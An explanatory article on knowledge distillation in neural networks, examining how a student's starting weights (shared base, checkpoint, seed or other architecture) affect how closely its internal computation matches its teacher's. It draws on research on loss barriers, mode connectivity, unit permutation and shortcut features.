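# How a shared starting point affects how closely a distilled student resembles its teacher

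## What counts as a shared starting point, and what counts as mechanistic closeness?

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers use it to transfer much of a large model's ability to a small one, or to combine several specialised models into one. The student's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can start as a copy of the teacher's, as a copy of the model the teacher was trained from, or as random numbers unrelated to either. The choice may affect two things that test scores do not measure: whether the student reaches its answers by the same internal computation as the teacher, and whether it picks up some of the teacher's tendencies from data with no visible relation to them, an effect known as subliminal learning.

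The term distillation comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They thought researchers too readily equated a network's knowledge with its weights, which made it hard to see how a model could change form but keep its knowledge. They instead treated the knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. On that view, the student's starting weights matter little as long as it learns the right mapping, so the view leaves out most of what research on starting points examines.

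### The imitation loss

A network that sorts inputs into classes ends by producing one raw score, or logit, per class. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

A student trained on hard labels gets one answer per input from the teacher, while one trained on soft labels gets the teacher's full set of probabilities. The probabilities for wrong answers also carry information. In Hinton and colleagues' example, a classifier shown a picture of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a very small probability, but one far larger than it gives "carrot". The difference reflects what the classifier has learned about which things look alike. Raising the temperature $\tau$ above its normal value of 1 flattens the distribution, making such small probabilities large enough to influence training.

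With teacher probabilities $p^T$ and student probabilities $p^S$, both at temperature $\tau$, the imitation loss is

$$L = -\tau^2 \sum_j p^T_j \log p^S_j$$

The distillation loss is lowest when the student's and teacher's distributions are equal. The factor $\tau^2$ compensates for gradients shrinking at high temperature. Many recipes add a second term that rewards the correct answer. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, leave that term out of their main experiments to measure fidelity (how closely the student's predictions match the teacher's) separately from accuracy. They also rely heavily on self-distillation, where student and teacher have the same architecture. Lack of capacity cannot then explain a mismatch, because a student with the teacher's weights would match it perfectly.

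A language model is also a classifier. At each position in a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or word fragment), so the same loss applies at each position. In hard-label distillation, the teacher generates text and the student learns to predict it without access to the probabilities the teacher assigned to alternative tokens.

The choice of who writes the training text is separate from the choice between hard and soft labels. If the teacher writes it, the student trains only on contexts the teacher tends to produce, and one early mistake of its own can lead it into contexts its training never covered. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares learning from the teacher's text to watching a grandmaster's chess games, and on-policy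 distillation to having a teacher grade each of your own moves.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, describe one training step of this kind. The student receives 32 prompts, each the first 64 tokens of a document, and continues each by up to 128 tokens. A filter discards continuations that mention the trait under study. For the remaining text, the teacher and student each compute a next-token distribution at every position the student wrote. The loss is the average divergence between the two distributions, and the update changes only the student. The teacher writes none of the text, so it influences the student only through its next-token probabilities.

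The divergence in question is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

KL divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical, and it is not symmetric. Forward KL, with the teacher as $P$, requires the student to put some probability wherever the teacher does. Reverse KL, with the student as $P$, penalizes the student for putting probability where the teacher puts little, but the student may leave parts of the teacher's distribution uncovered. Tang and colleagues compute reverse KL over the whole vocabulary in their main on-policy experiments. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two versions that need less computation. One compares only a subset of high-probability tokens, and the other, the most common in earlier work, uses only the token the student sampled.

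### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Most students that matter in practice start as trained language models and are then fine-tuned, which means they are trained further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Full fine-tuning starts from the trained weights and may change all of them.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, restricts the change. In the method of Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, a trained weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns stays frozen, and training adjusts only an addition to it:

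$$W = W_0 + BA$$

$B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r is much smaller than both $d$ and $k$. For a 768 by 768 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. The rank limits how complex the change $BA$ can be, because $BA$ can respond to only $r$ independent directions in the layer's input. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so $BA$ is initially zero and a LoRA student starts out computing exactly what its base computes.

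### Starting points in order of nearness

The table orders the possible starting points by how much training history the student and teacher share. Its language-model examples come from Pythia, a suite of small open models built for research, and OLMo, another open model family.

| The student starts from | What it shares with the teacher at the outset | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's final weights | Everything, so the imitation loss is already at its minimum | A copy of a trained ResNet-20 image classifier, in Stanton and colleagues |
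| The teacher's trained base | All training up to the teacher's fine-tuning | A fresh Pythia-160M, with a teacher that is Pythia-160M fine-tuned to favour bears, in Tang and colleagues |
| A checkpoint (saved copy) from the same training run | The random initial weights and part of the training | Pythia-160M after 85,000 of its 143,000 training steps, with a teacher built on the final checkpoint, in Tang and colleagues |
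| The same random seed | The random initial weights only | An untrained ResNet-20 with the weights the teacher had before training, in Stanton and colleagues |
| The same architecture with another seed | The shape of the network | Pythia-160M and its sibling "full-seed1", which has its own initial weights and data order, in Tang and colleagues |
| Another architecture | No weights, though perhaps training text or vocabulary | Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B, in Tang and colleagues |

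Some starting points fall between the rows. Stanton and colleagues also start students at a weighted mix of the teacher's final weights and random ones, $\lambda\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\lambda)\theta_{\text{random}}$, so raising $\lambda$ moves the start closer to the teacher. Intermediate checkpoints fall between the seed, which is step zero of a training run, and the finished base, which is its last step. A checkpoint from step 1,000 has far more in common with the seed than with the finished base.

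The trained base is the starting point of most practical interest. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers of leading models increasingly train several specialists from one checkpoint and then combine them into a single model. In the paper's own industrial case, six specialists branch from one checkpoint, and on-policy distillation combines their skills in a single student. The student starts from the plain average of the checkpoint's weights and those of all six teachers, rather than from the checkpoint itself. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) describes five specialists with a common base and notes that their common architecture and vocabulary permit both weight averaging and token-by-token distillation.

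### A shared seed is not a shared base

A seed is a number that starts a random-number generator, which produces a network's random initial weights. These weights contain no knowledge of language or images, so the network gives useless answers until it is trained. Only 50 of the 148 blocks of weights in Pythia-160M start out random, and the other 98 start at fixed values whatever the seed.

Two models that share a base share its pretraining as well as its seed. For Pythia-160M, pretraining took 143,000 steps of 1,024 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long, or about 300 billion tokens. Models that share only a seed go through pretraining separately, possibly in a different order or on different text, so the seed guarantees nothing about what they later learn. Models that share a base diverge only at fine-tuning. In Tang and colleagues' on-policy set-up, the student is fine-tuned on 20,000 continuations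 of at most 128 tokens each, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the number of tokens used in pretraining.

The confusion comes partly from ambiguous terms. "Initialization" can mean the random weights at the start of all training or the weights at the start of distillation, which for a language model are usually those of a trained base. Both senses appear in Tang and colleagues' paper. "Same seed" is also ambiguous. The student may start distillation from the teacher's untrained random weights, as in the table, or it may be a finished model trained separately from the same random weights, as with the Pythia models that differ only in data order. In a LoRA run, the seed often refers to the random values in $A$, so two students can have different seeds and an identical base.

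The labels on released models can also be wrong about their starting points. Three public "weight-seed" variants of Pythia-160M were each meant to have their own random initial weights. Tang and colleagues compared the saved files and found that the variants did have different weights at step 0, but that by step 1 all three had exact copies of Pythia-160M's initial weights. Anyone who used these models to study the effect of different seeds was therefore studying models with the same initial weights. Tang and colleagues had to train replacements.

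### Why networks of different shapes cannot share all their weights

Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M differ in the number and width of their layers. The larger model has weights with no counterpart in the smaller, so the two can't have the same initial weights, even if both runs used the same seed. For the same reason, nobody can average the two models or draw a straight line between them in weight space.

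A student can also start with part of its teacher's weights. The student in *On the Effectiveness of Compact Biomedical Transformers* (2022) copies its teacher's embedding weights, which turn tokens into vectors, and every second layer, so it has to keep the teacher's width. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports a more elaborate version, in which the developers prune a larger model to a target size, train the result on the larger model's logits, and repeat the procedure for the next size down. The six rows of the table do not capture these kinds of inheritance.

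In distillation, the teacher and student can have different architectures as long as their outputs can be compared. When two language models have different vocabularies, Tang and colleagues compute the loss only on the token IDs that represent the same token in both.

### Same answers, different computation

Take the task of reporting whether exactly one of two switches, $a$ and $b$, is on (1) or off (0). Two small networks of identical shape, each with two hidden units, both solve it. The first adds the switches:

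$$h_1 = \max(0,\, a+b), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\, a+b-1), \quad \text{output} = h_1 - 2h_2$$

The second compares them:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, a-b), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\, b-a), \quad \text{output} = h_1 + h_2$$

| Switches $(a, b)$ | Hidden units, adding network | Hidden units, comparing network | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
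| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The two networks give the same output on every input the task allows, but only the comparing network's internal values still show which switch is on. If either network were the teacher, any loss computed from these four outputs would be the same for a student that copied its method and a student that found the other one. Which method the student learned would have to depend on something else, and the starting weights are an obvious candidate.

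"Mechanistic closeness" is the degree to which two models reach their outputs by the same internal computation. Nobody measures this directly in large networks, so researchers use proxies. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, divides the common measures into functional measures, which compare outputs, and representational measures, which compare activations (the values of the hidden units). Studies of starting points also compare weights and responses to altered inputs.

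Outputs can be compared by top-1 agreement, the share of inputs on which the two models' most probable answers coincide, or by average KL divergence, which compares their full probability distributions. Both measures need a control. Stanton and colleagues point out that a model with 75% accuracy must agree with one of 95% accuracy on at least 70% of inputs, even if the two were trained independently. They therefore also measure how well the teacher agrees with a student of an independent teacher. The adding and comparing networks score perfectly on both measures even though their mechanisms differ, which shows the basic weakness of judging mechanism from outputs.

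For activations the usual measure is centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks. Matching units one by one would be hopeless, since unit 5 in one network has no reason to correspond to unit 5 in another. CKA instead asks which examples look alike to each network, and then whether the two patterns of likeness match. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the two networks' activations for the same examples, one row per example and with each column's mean subtracted, then

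$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^{\mathsf T}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\mathsf T}X\|_F \,\|Y^{\mathsf T}Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1. It works for layers of different widths, and it ignores reordering of the units, rotation and overall scale. For the two switch networks it comes to about 0.04. A high value is weaker evidence than a low one, because two networks can hold the same information at some layer and use it differently afterwards.

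The simplest way to compare two networks' weights is to measure the distance between them, which requires weights of identical shapes. This distance can overstate the difference. For example, swapping the two hidden units of the adding network, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the computation. A subtler measure is the loss barrier, which is how much the loss rises along the straight line from one set of weights to the other.

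Altered inputs come closest to testing the mechanism. Setting both switches to 0.5, a value the task never uses, makes the adding network output 1 and the comparing network output 0. A similar test for image classifiers changes the background and leaves the object alone. If one model's answers change and the other's do not, the two were relying on different features, even if they agreed closely on ordinary pictures.

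An experimenter can also intervene on the activations with a steering vector, a direction added to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. Tang and colleagues extract one by running a fine-tuned teacher and its untuned base on the same 1,024 prompts and averaging the difference between their activations at a given layer. They then add a multiple of that average to the same layer of another model. If that model then shows the teacher's preference, the direction has a similar effect in both models. Models with a common base are more likely to pass this test because their internal directions had the same meaning until fine-tuning began.

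## Do networks that start from the same weights stay in the same region of weight space?

Two networks with the same architecture are two points in weight space, which has one dimension for every weight. To find out whether training left them in the same region, researchers draw a straight line between the points and test the networks that lie along it. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of weights and $L$ is the loss, the loss barrier is

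$$\max_{0 \le t \le 1} \; L\big((1-t)A + tB\big) - \big[(1-t)L(A) + tL(B)\big]$$

The bracket is what the loss would be if it changed evenly from one end of the line to the other, and the barrier is the most that the actual loss exceeds this value. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula. Many other papers subtract the average of the two networks' losses instead, which gives the same result when both networks have the same loss, and some use the error rate in place of the loss. Two networks are linearly connected when the barrier between them is close to zero.

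### Two identical functions with a barrier between them

A barrier does not prove that two networks compute different things. Write $\mathrm{relu}(z)$ for $\max(0, z)$, and take a network with one input and two hidden units:

$$A(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x) + \mathrm{relu}(-x)$$

In network $A$, one hidden unit is zero and the other equals $|x|$, whatever the sign of $x$, so the network outputs $|x|$. Network $B$ has the same two units in the opposite order and also outputs $|x|$. The incoming weights of the hidden units are $(1, -1)$ in $A$ and $(-1, 1)$ in $B$, and the outgoing weights are all 1. At a fraction $t$ of the way from $A$ to $B$, the incoming weights are $(1-2t)$ and $-(1-2t)$, so the network outputs $|1-2t| \cdot |x|$. A quarter of the way along, it outputs $|x|/2$. Halfway along, both incoming weights are zero and the network outputs zero for every input. With squared error as the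 loss and inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the loss is 0 at both ends and 1/3 in the middle, so the barrier is 1/3. Swapping the order of $B$'s units turns it into $A$, which removes the barrier.

A basin is a region in which trained networks are linearly connected. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) define it formally as a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, where the loss stays near its average at most points and rises just outside. They require straight lines because low-loss curves are too easy to find. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) found such curves between separately trained image generators, and between separately trained models that match images to captions. Their algorithm moves one network towards the other a few layers at a time and retrains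 it after each move. Some earlier theory and experiments suggest that nearly any two good networks can be joined by a low-loss curve. If so, finding one is little evidence that the two networks had a common origin.

### A shared seed is rarely enough

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained an image classifier for $k$ steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with its own random data order and image augmentations. They then measured how far the error rose along the straight line between the copies' final weights, and counted a rise of less than 2% as no barrier. The copies share only their initial weights when $k$ is zero, and also share the first part of training when $k$ is larger.

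| Network and dataset | Shared training needed for linear connection | Share of the full run |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet on MNIST (handwritten digits) | None | 0% |
| VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1,000 steps | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | 2,000 steps | 3% |
| Inception-v3 on ImageNet (large photographs) | 28 epochs | 16% |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 18 epochs | 20% |

When two networks shared only a seed, their error reached the level of random guessing somewhere on the line between their weights for every pair except LeNet's, where it rose by less than a percentage point. ResNet-20 has about as many weights as LeNet (274,000 and 266,000), so the number of weights does not explain the exception.

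Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, which could have produced the same pattern. Frankle and colleagues tested this on ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by giving every copy a full-length run after its split, and the barriers were indistinguishable from before. The exact thresholds are less firm because they were measured on test images. On training images, ResNet-50 needed a later split, and Inception-v3 had a barrier at every split tested.

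Kwok and colleagues tested whether the random data order causes the barrier between networks that start from the same weights. They trained two copies of a ResNet-20 on identical data in an identical order, after slightly altering the weights of one copy. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce a barrier by the end of training. The same small alterations had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only alterations as large as a tenth the size of the initial weights produced any barrier. Wider, shallower networks and a slower initial increase in the learning rate made early training less sensitive to alterations, but even together they did not remove the barrier.

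The divergence therefore comes from the early phase of training, which amplifies any difference. A student that starts from its teacher's random initial weights but trains on an imitation loss gets different gradients from the first step, which is a much larger disturbance than changing one weight. Sharing those initial weights alone gives little reason to expect the student to finish in the teacher's basin. This reasoning does not apply to a student that starts near the teacher's final weights.

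Branches need to share the same early run to stay together, and training for the same length of time before the split is not enough. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) compares branches that split off from two different early runs at the same epoch and then trained on data in the same order. These branches were not linearly connected, and their weight matrices disagreed in their top singular vectors, the directions in which a matrix acts most strongly.

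The absence of a loss barrier is a fairly lenient test of whether two branches are in the same region of weight space, so branches that pass it may be less close than they seem. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the splitting experiment on a ResNet-110 and also measures how sharply the loss surface curves along the line between the branches. Differences in curvature persisted even for splits late enough that the loss barrier had disappeared.

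### A shared base usually is

Fine-tuning is an extreme case of the splitting experiment, since the two copies share a complete earlier training run. Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned copies of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on four kinds of image: chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and quick hand drawings. For comparison, they trained the same architecture on each task from random weights.

Neyshabur and colleagues tested for barriers on the X-rays, photographs and drawings. They found no barrier between two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained network. They found a clear one between two networks trained from random weights, even when both started from the same random weights.

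They also compared the networks' activations with CKA, where 1 means that the patterns of likeness match, and measured the distance between their weights:

| Measure | Two networks fine-tuned from one base | Two networks trained from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| CKA on X-rays, first layer | 0.67 | 0.002 |
| CKA on X-rays, first group of blocks | 0.82 | 0.009 |
| CKA on X-rays, second group | 0.61 | 0.0004 |
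| CKA on X-rays, third group | 0.41 | 0.0004 |
| CKA on X-rays, fourth group | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Weight distance, X-rays | 200 | 255 |
| Weight distance, photographs | 193 | 815 |
| Weight distance, clip art | 178 | 822 |
| Weight distance, drawings | 219 | 777 |

The fine-tuned pair are far more alike at every depth, but their similarity falls towards the output, where it is only 0.16, so networks in one basin can still have quite different late features. The X-ray rows also show that weight distance is a poor guide to feature similarity, because the two kinds of pair differ greatly in CKA but have fairly similar weight distances, 200 and 255.

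The fine-tuned pairs also made more similar mistakes, with fewer images that one network got right and the other got wrong. This is partly because networks that start from a pretrained base are more accurate, so they have fewer mistakes on which to differ. The barriers and the CKA scores are better evidence, since accuracy alone does not determine either.

Language models mostly follow the same pattern. *Model Merging* (2026), an overview of model-combining methods, reports that models fine-tuned from one base are much more linearly connected than models trained from different seeds. It attributes this partly to pretraining, which has already settled what each unit does. Engineers use this connection when they fine-tune one base several times with different settings and average the weights instead of keeping only the best model.

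Networks that start from the same weights do not always stay in the same region. Juneja and colleagues found that copies of one language model can land in separate basins when fine-tuned with different random noise. Kwok and colleagues studied how the chance of this changes with the amount of pretraining. They used MultiBERT, a family of language models trained to study the effects of random seeds. They fine-tuned copies of checkpoints taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining, and altered one copy's weights during fine-tuning. The most heavily pretrained checkpoint had the largest barriers between copies on two of the tasks, which test whether a sentence answers a question and whether one sentence follows from another. OLMo models fine-tuned on school mathematics problems could also become less stable with more pretraining. Kwok and colleagues suspect that very long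 pretraining makes a model brittle, but they did not test this. MultiBERT went through its training text about 100 times, far more than is usual for recent models.

### How early can two language models part?

Two models might also split before pretraining ends. The best evidence on barriers concerns late splits. In *A Night at the LLM Zoo*, Biggs, Soro and colleagues (2026) trained a hundred GPT-2 models at each of three sizes (51, 124 and 355 million weights). All models of one size shared the first 85% of training, and each then spent the last 15% on its own mixture of web text, books, mathematics, code and French. They found no barrier at any size, so they could work with the weights directly, without first matching up the units.

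That holds even though models trained on different mixtures had moved away from the common checkpoint in nearly perpendicular directions. Models trained on the same mixture had moved in similar directions. But a split at 85% is an easy test, because training takes smaller steps as it goes on. On the planned schedule, the learning rate had by then fallen to about 15% of its peak. Developers also rely on late splits. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) branches a language model from one checkpoint partway through its training, then averages the branches without any alignment, since each weight has a direct counterpart in every branch.

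For earlier splits the evidence is indirect. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained small models that read text one byte at a time, for a total of 200 bytes per weight. They split some runs after only 1, 5, 25 or 125 bytes per weight, and the branches then saw the same remaining text in different orders. Instead of barriers, they measured how much the branches disagreed, as the improvement in loss from pooling two models' predictions. Two models that always agree gain nothing from pooling. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared the result with the disagreement between fully independent runs. If $b$ is the point of the split and $T$ the length of the whole run, the share of disagreement lost is roughly

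$$0.857 \left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

At the four splits they used, the formula gives:

| Split after | Share of training in common | Disagreement lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 byte per weight | 0.5% | 8% |
| 5 bytes per weight | 2.5% | 17% |
| 25 bytes per weight | 12.5% | 34% |
| 125 bytes per weight | 62.5% | 70% |

The formula breaks down near the end of the run. Models that share all their training cannot disagree, but the formula predicts only an 86% reduction in disagreement. Over the range tested, the branches' predictions become more alike gradually, with no sudden jump. All shared training brings them closer, and the earliest training does so fastest.

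This gradual curve differs from the results for image classifiers, where the barrier vanished once the copies had shared a small part of training. The two findings are compatible because the curve measures disagreement between networks, not the barrier between them. A pair of ResNet-20 networks needed to share 3% of training to be linearly connected. If the byte models' formula applied to that pair, which nobody has tested, the two networks would still have more than 80% of the disagreement of independent networks. Two models could thus enter a common basin early and still learn noticeably different functions inside it. The earliest point at which copies of a large language model can split and stay linearly connected remains unknown, because Biggs and colleagues measured barriers only after late splits, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, who split early, did not measure them.

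Branches trained with LoRA stay even closer together. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained pairs of LoRA additions on the 125-byte checkpoint, and the pairs disagreed only a quarter to half as much as branches whose weights were all free to change. Even with a rank of half the model's width, the pairs disagreed less than half as much. Two LoRA students of one base therefore resemble each other partly because LoRA limits how much they can differ.

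### How much of the gap is only a relabelling?

The swapped-unit example suggests that the barriers between independent networks might not mean much. Any hidden layer can have its units reordered without changing what the network computes, as long as the connections move with them. If $P$ is a matrix that reorders the units of layer $\ell$, the change is

$$W_\ell' = P W_\ell, \qquad b_\ell' = P b_\ell, \qquad W_{\ell+1}' = W_{\ell+1} P^{\mathsf T}$$

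where $W$ stands for a layer's weights and $b$ for its biases. A ResNet-50 has about $10^{55109}$ such reorderings. Which one a training run arrives at depends only on chance, so two independent runs have practically no prospect of matching. In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that this accounts for the barriers: most networks found by ordinary training could be reordered so that no barrier remained between them.

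In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) tested the conjecture with three ways of finding a good reordering. Activation matching pairs units that respond similarly to the same inputs. Weight matching pairs units with similar connections and needs no data. Finding the best weight match is computationally intractable for networks with more than two layers, so the algorithm finds the best order for one layer while holding the others fixed, and cycles through the layers until nothing changes. This usually takes between a few seconds and a few minutes. The third method trains the reordering directly to lower the loss of the network halfway along the line. It gave the lowest barriers but required by far the most computation.

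After matching, two independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 had no barrier between them. On ImageNet, matching lowered the barrier but did not remove it. Ainsworth and colleagues suspected that matching would work better on wider networks. They also constructed networks that solve a task but that no reordering can connect, so the conjecture could at best hold for the kind of solution ordinary training finds.

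Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that widening networks makes linear connection much more likely even with no reordering. A common explanation for the benefit of width had been that a wider layer offers more reorderings to choose from. They argue instead that each layer of the averaged network outputs a weighted sum of the two original layers' outputs, so the average behaves like the two networks working side by side. A flat line between two very wide networks may therefore show only that the averaged network has enough capacity for both.

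Reordering units by weight matching also failed to lower the barrier at all between Kwok and colleagues' twin ResNet-20s, which had started with the same weights apart from a tiny alteration. The twins' units had started in the same order, so there may have been little to relabel. A better matching method might still lower the barrier, but the result suggests that runs from one seed come to compute different functions. Comparisons of the twins' activations support this, because twins with larger barriers also had less similar representations.

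In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, reordering neurons is not the only way to change the weights without changing what the network computes. Every layer reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. After some adjustments for the normalization layers, this vector can be rotated without affecting the output if every layer that reads or writes it is changed to match. Within an attention head, certain pairs of matrices can also change together so that their product stays the same. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, took pairs of separately trained models and first matched them by weights alone. They then used gradient descent to adjust the rotations and other continuous changes in both models, aiming to lower the loss of networks whose weights lie between the two.

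For a language model, a barrier of $b$ multiplies perplexity by $e^b$. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is choosing. The barriers on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, were:

| Pair of separately trained models | Barrier before matching | Barrier after learned matching |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 0.18 |
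| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 |

Matching by weights alone barely helped. It lowered the Pythia-160M barrier only to 6.04 and raised the Pythia-410M barrier to 5.65. Learned matching removed most of the barrier for every pair, but the OLMo models still had a perplexity of about 52 halfway between them, against 11 or 12 at either end. The difference between the Pythia and OLMo results is hard to explain because Li and Shen do not state whether the two models in each Pythia pair began from the same random weights. One model in each pair was trained on a large text collection and the other on the same collection without duplicates.

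The low Pythia figures probably overstate how well the models match. After learned matching, a network one tenth of the way along the line between two Pythia-410M models had a perplexity of 16.7, better than the 22.3 and 24.5 of the models at the ends. Matching doesn't change what the end models compute, so it can improve only the mixtures. Since the procedure trained on WikiText, some of the fall in the barrier must come from fitting the mixtures to that text. On multiple-choice science questions, a matched Pythia-410M mixture scored 60%, compared with 81.5% for the original model.

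Part of the gap between independently trained networks is therefore only a difference in how their hidden units are ordered. The rest may be a real difference in computation, which even very small networks can have. For example, the adding and comparing networks both report whether exactly one of two switches is on, but no reordering of hidden units turns one method into the other. Each network has two hidden units, so there are only two ways to line them up. Either way, the network halfway between them has a mean squared error of 0.53, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering one half. In a large network, it is much harder to separate the two sources of a barrier, because a failed match may mean either that the computations differ or that the search missed the right alignment.

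If a student and its teacher share a trained base, their units usually still correspond, so the difference between their weights mostly reflects what fine-tuning and distillation changed. If they were pretrained separately, the raw difference also reflects the arbitrary order of units in each network, so a large weight distance or a high loss barrier between them is weak evidence that they work differently.

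## Does a low-loss straight line between two networks mean they work the same way?

A student and a teacher fine-tuned from one base usually have no loss barrier between them. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) studies how barriers relate to mechanisms, but its main claim concerns networks that do have a barrier between them. It therefore doesn't support the conclusion that the student and teacher reach their answers in the same way.

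### Defining a mechanism by what a network ignores

Lubana and colleagues treat each image as the product of several independent attributes, such as the shape of the object and the background behind it. An intervention changes one attribute, leaves the others alone and keeps the original label. Write $D$ for the dataset and $D_{i \leftarrow \alpha}$ for the same dataset with attribute $i$ set to the value $\alpha$ in every image. A network with weights $\theta$ is invariant to changes in attribute $i$ if they do not affect its loss on average:

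$$L(\theta; D) = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\big[L(\theta; D_{i \leftarrow \alpha})\big]$$

If $I(\theta)$ is the set of interventions to which the network is invariant, two networks are mechanistically similar when $I(\theta_1) = I(\theta_2)$.

Suppose that every cow in the training pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand. One classifier learns to recognise the animal's shape and another learns to recognise the background, and both label every training picture correctly. The shape classifier still labels a cow on a beach "cow", but the background classifier labels it "camel". The two are mechanistically dissimilar because they are invariant to different changes, the shape classifier to changes of background and the background classifier to changes of shape. Testing one attribute at a time is enough, because a network that is invariant to each of two changes is also invariant to both together.

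The definition of mechanistic similarity covers which attributes a network uses but not how it combines them, so it is a weaker property than having the same internal computation. In the two-switch task, randomizing either switch makes both the adding network and the comparing network wrong half the time. Neither network is invariant to either switch, so the two count as mechanistically similar even though their hidden units compute different things.

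### Networks with a planted shortcut

To get networks with known mechanisms, Lubana and colleagues added a box of 3 by 3 pixels, whose position indicated the class, to some of the images in CIFAR-10. Training favours easy cues, so a ResNet-18 trained on these images learned to rely on the box, and one trained on the plain images ignored it. They tested both kinds of network on images with the correct box, with no box, with a box in a random position, and with the original box on a picture from another class.

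They then looked for low-loss paths between the two kinds of network. They tried the straight line, the straight line after reordering the hidden units to match, and a quadratic curve:

$$\gamma(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta_{12} + t^2\,\theta_2$$

The middle point $\theta_{12}$ is a set of weights trained so that networks along the curve have a low loss on a chosen dataset. The straight lines had barriers even after reordering. The quadratic curves had no barriers on the data used to fit them, but accuracy on the altered test sets changed along the curves because the networks had to switch from relying on one attribute to relying on the other somewhere between the ends.

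A low-loss curve between two networks is no better evidence that they share a mechanism than that they share an origin. Under mild assumptions, if each layer has at least one more unit than it needs, a continuous path of zero loss connects any two networks that fit the data perfectly, whatever attributes they use. So any evidence of a shared mechanism would have to come from straight lines.

### Fine-tuning can leave the shortcut in place

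Lubana and colleagues next fine-tuned the box-reliant networks for 100 epochs on images without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network stayed linearly connected to the original and still relied on the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network stopped relying on the box. But when all the original training images had a correct box, even a small learning rate changed the network's mechanism and produced a barrier, because the network had learned nothing about the pictures themselves that it could reuse.

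In a second experiment, they trained on 47,500 images, a set share of which had boxes, and then fine-tuned on only 2,500 clean images. The table gives test accuracy when that share was 70%. A network that ignored the box would score about the same in the first three columns and about 10% (chance) in the last.

| Method | No box | Correct box | Random box | Box kept, picture swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
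| Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 74.9% | 98.8% | 16.3% | 91.1% |
| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.8% | 98.6% | 27.7% | 78.6% |
| Retraining only the last layer | 70.9% | 95.8% | 29.9% | 65.8% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 73.2% | 69.2% | 72.3% | 8.6% |
| The same, without the barrier term | 75.9% | 90.0% | 72.1% | 18.6% |
| The same, without the invariance term | 72.9% | 65.2% | 71.3% | 8.3% |

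After ordinary fine-tuning with a small learning rate, the network classified three quarters of clean images correctly. But when a box indicated a different class from the picture, the network usually predicted the class the box indicated, which testing on clean images alone would not have revealed.

Lubana and colleagues propose connectivity-based fine-tuning to remove the shortcut. It adds two terms to the ordinary loss on clean images. The barrier term pushes the loss on images with boxes towards 1 at a random point on the line between the current weights and the original ones. The invariance term brings the average activations for images with and without boxes closer together within each class.

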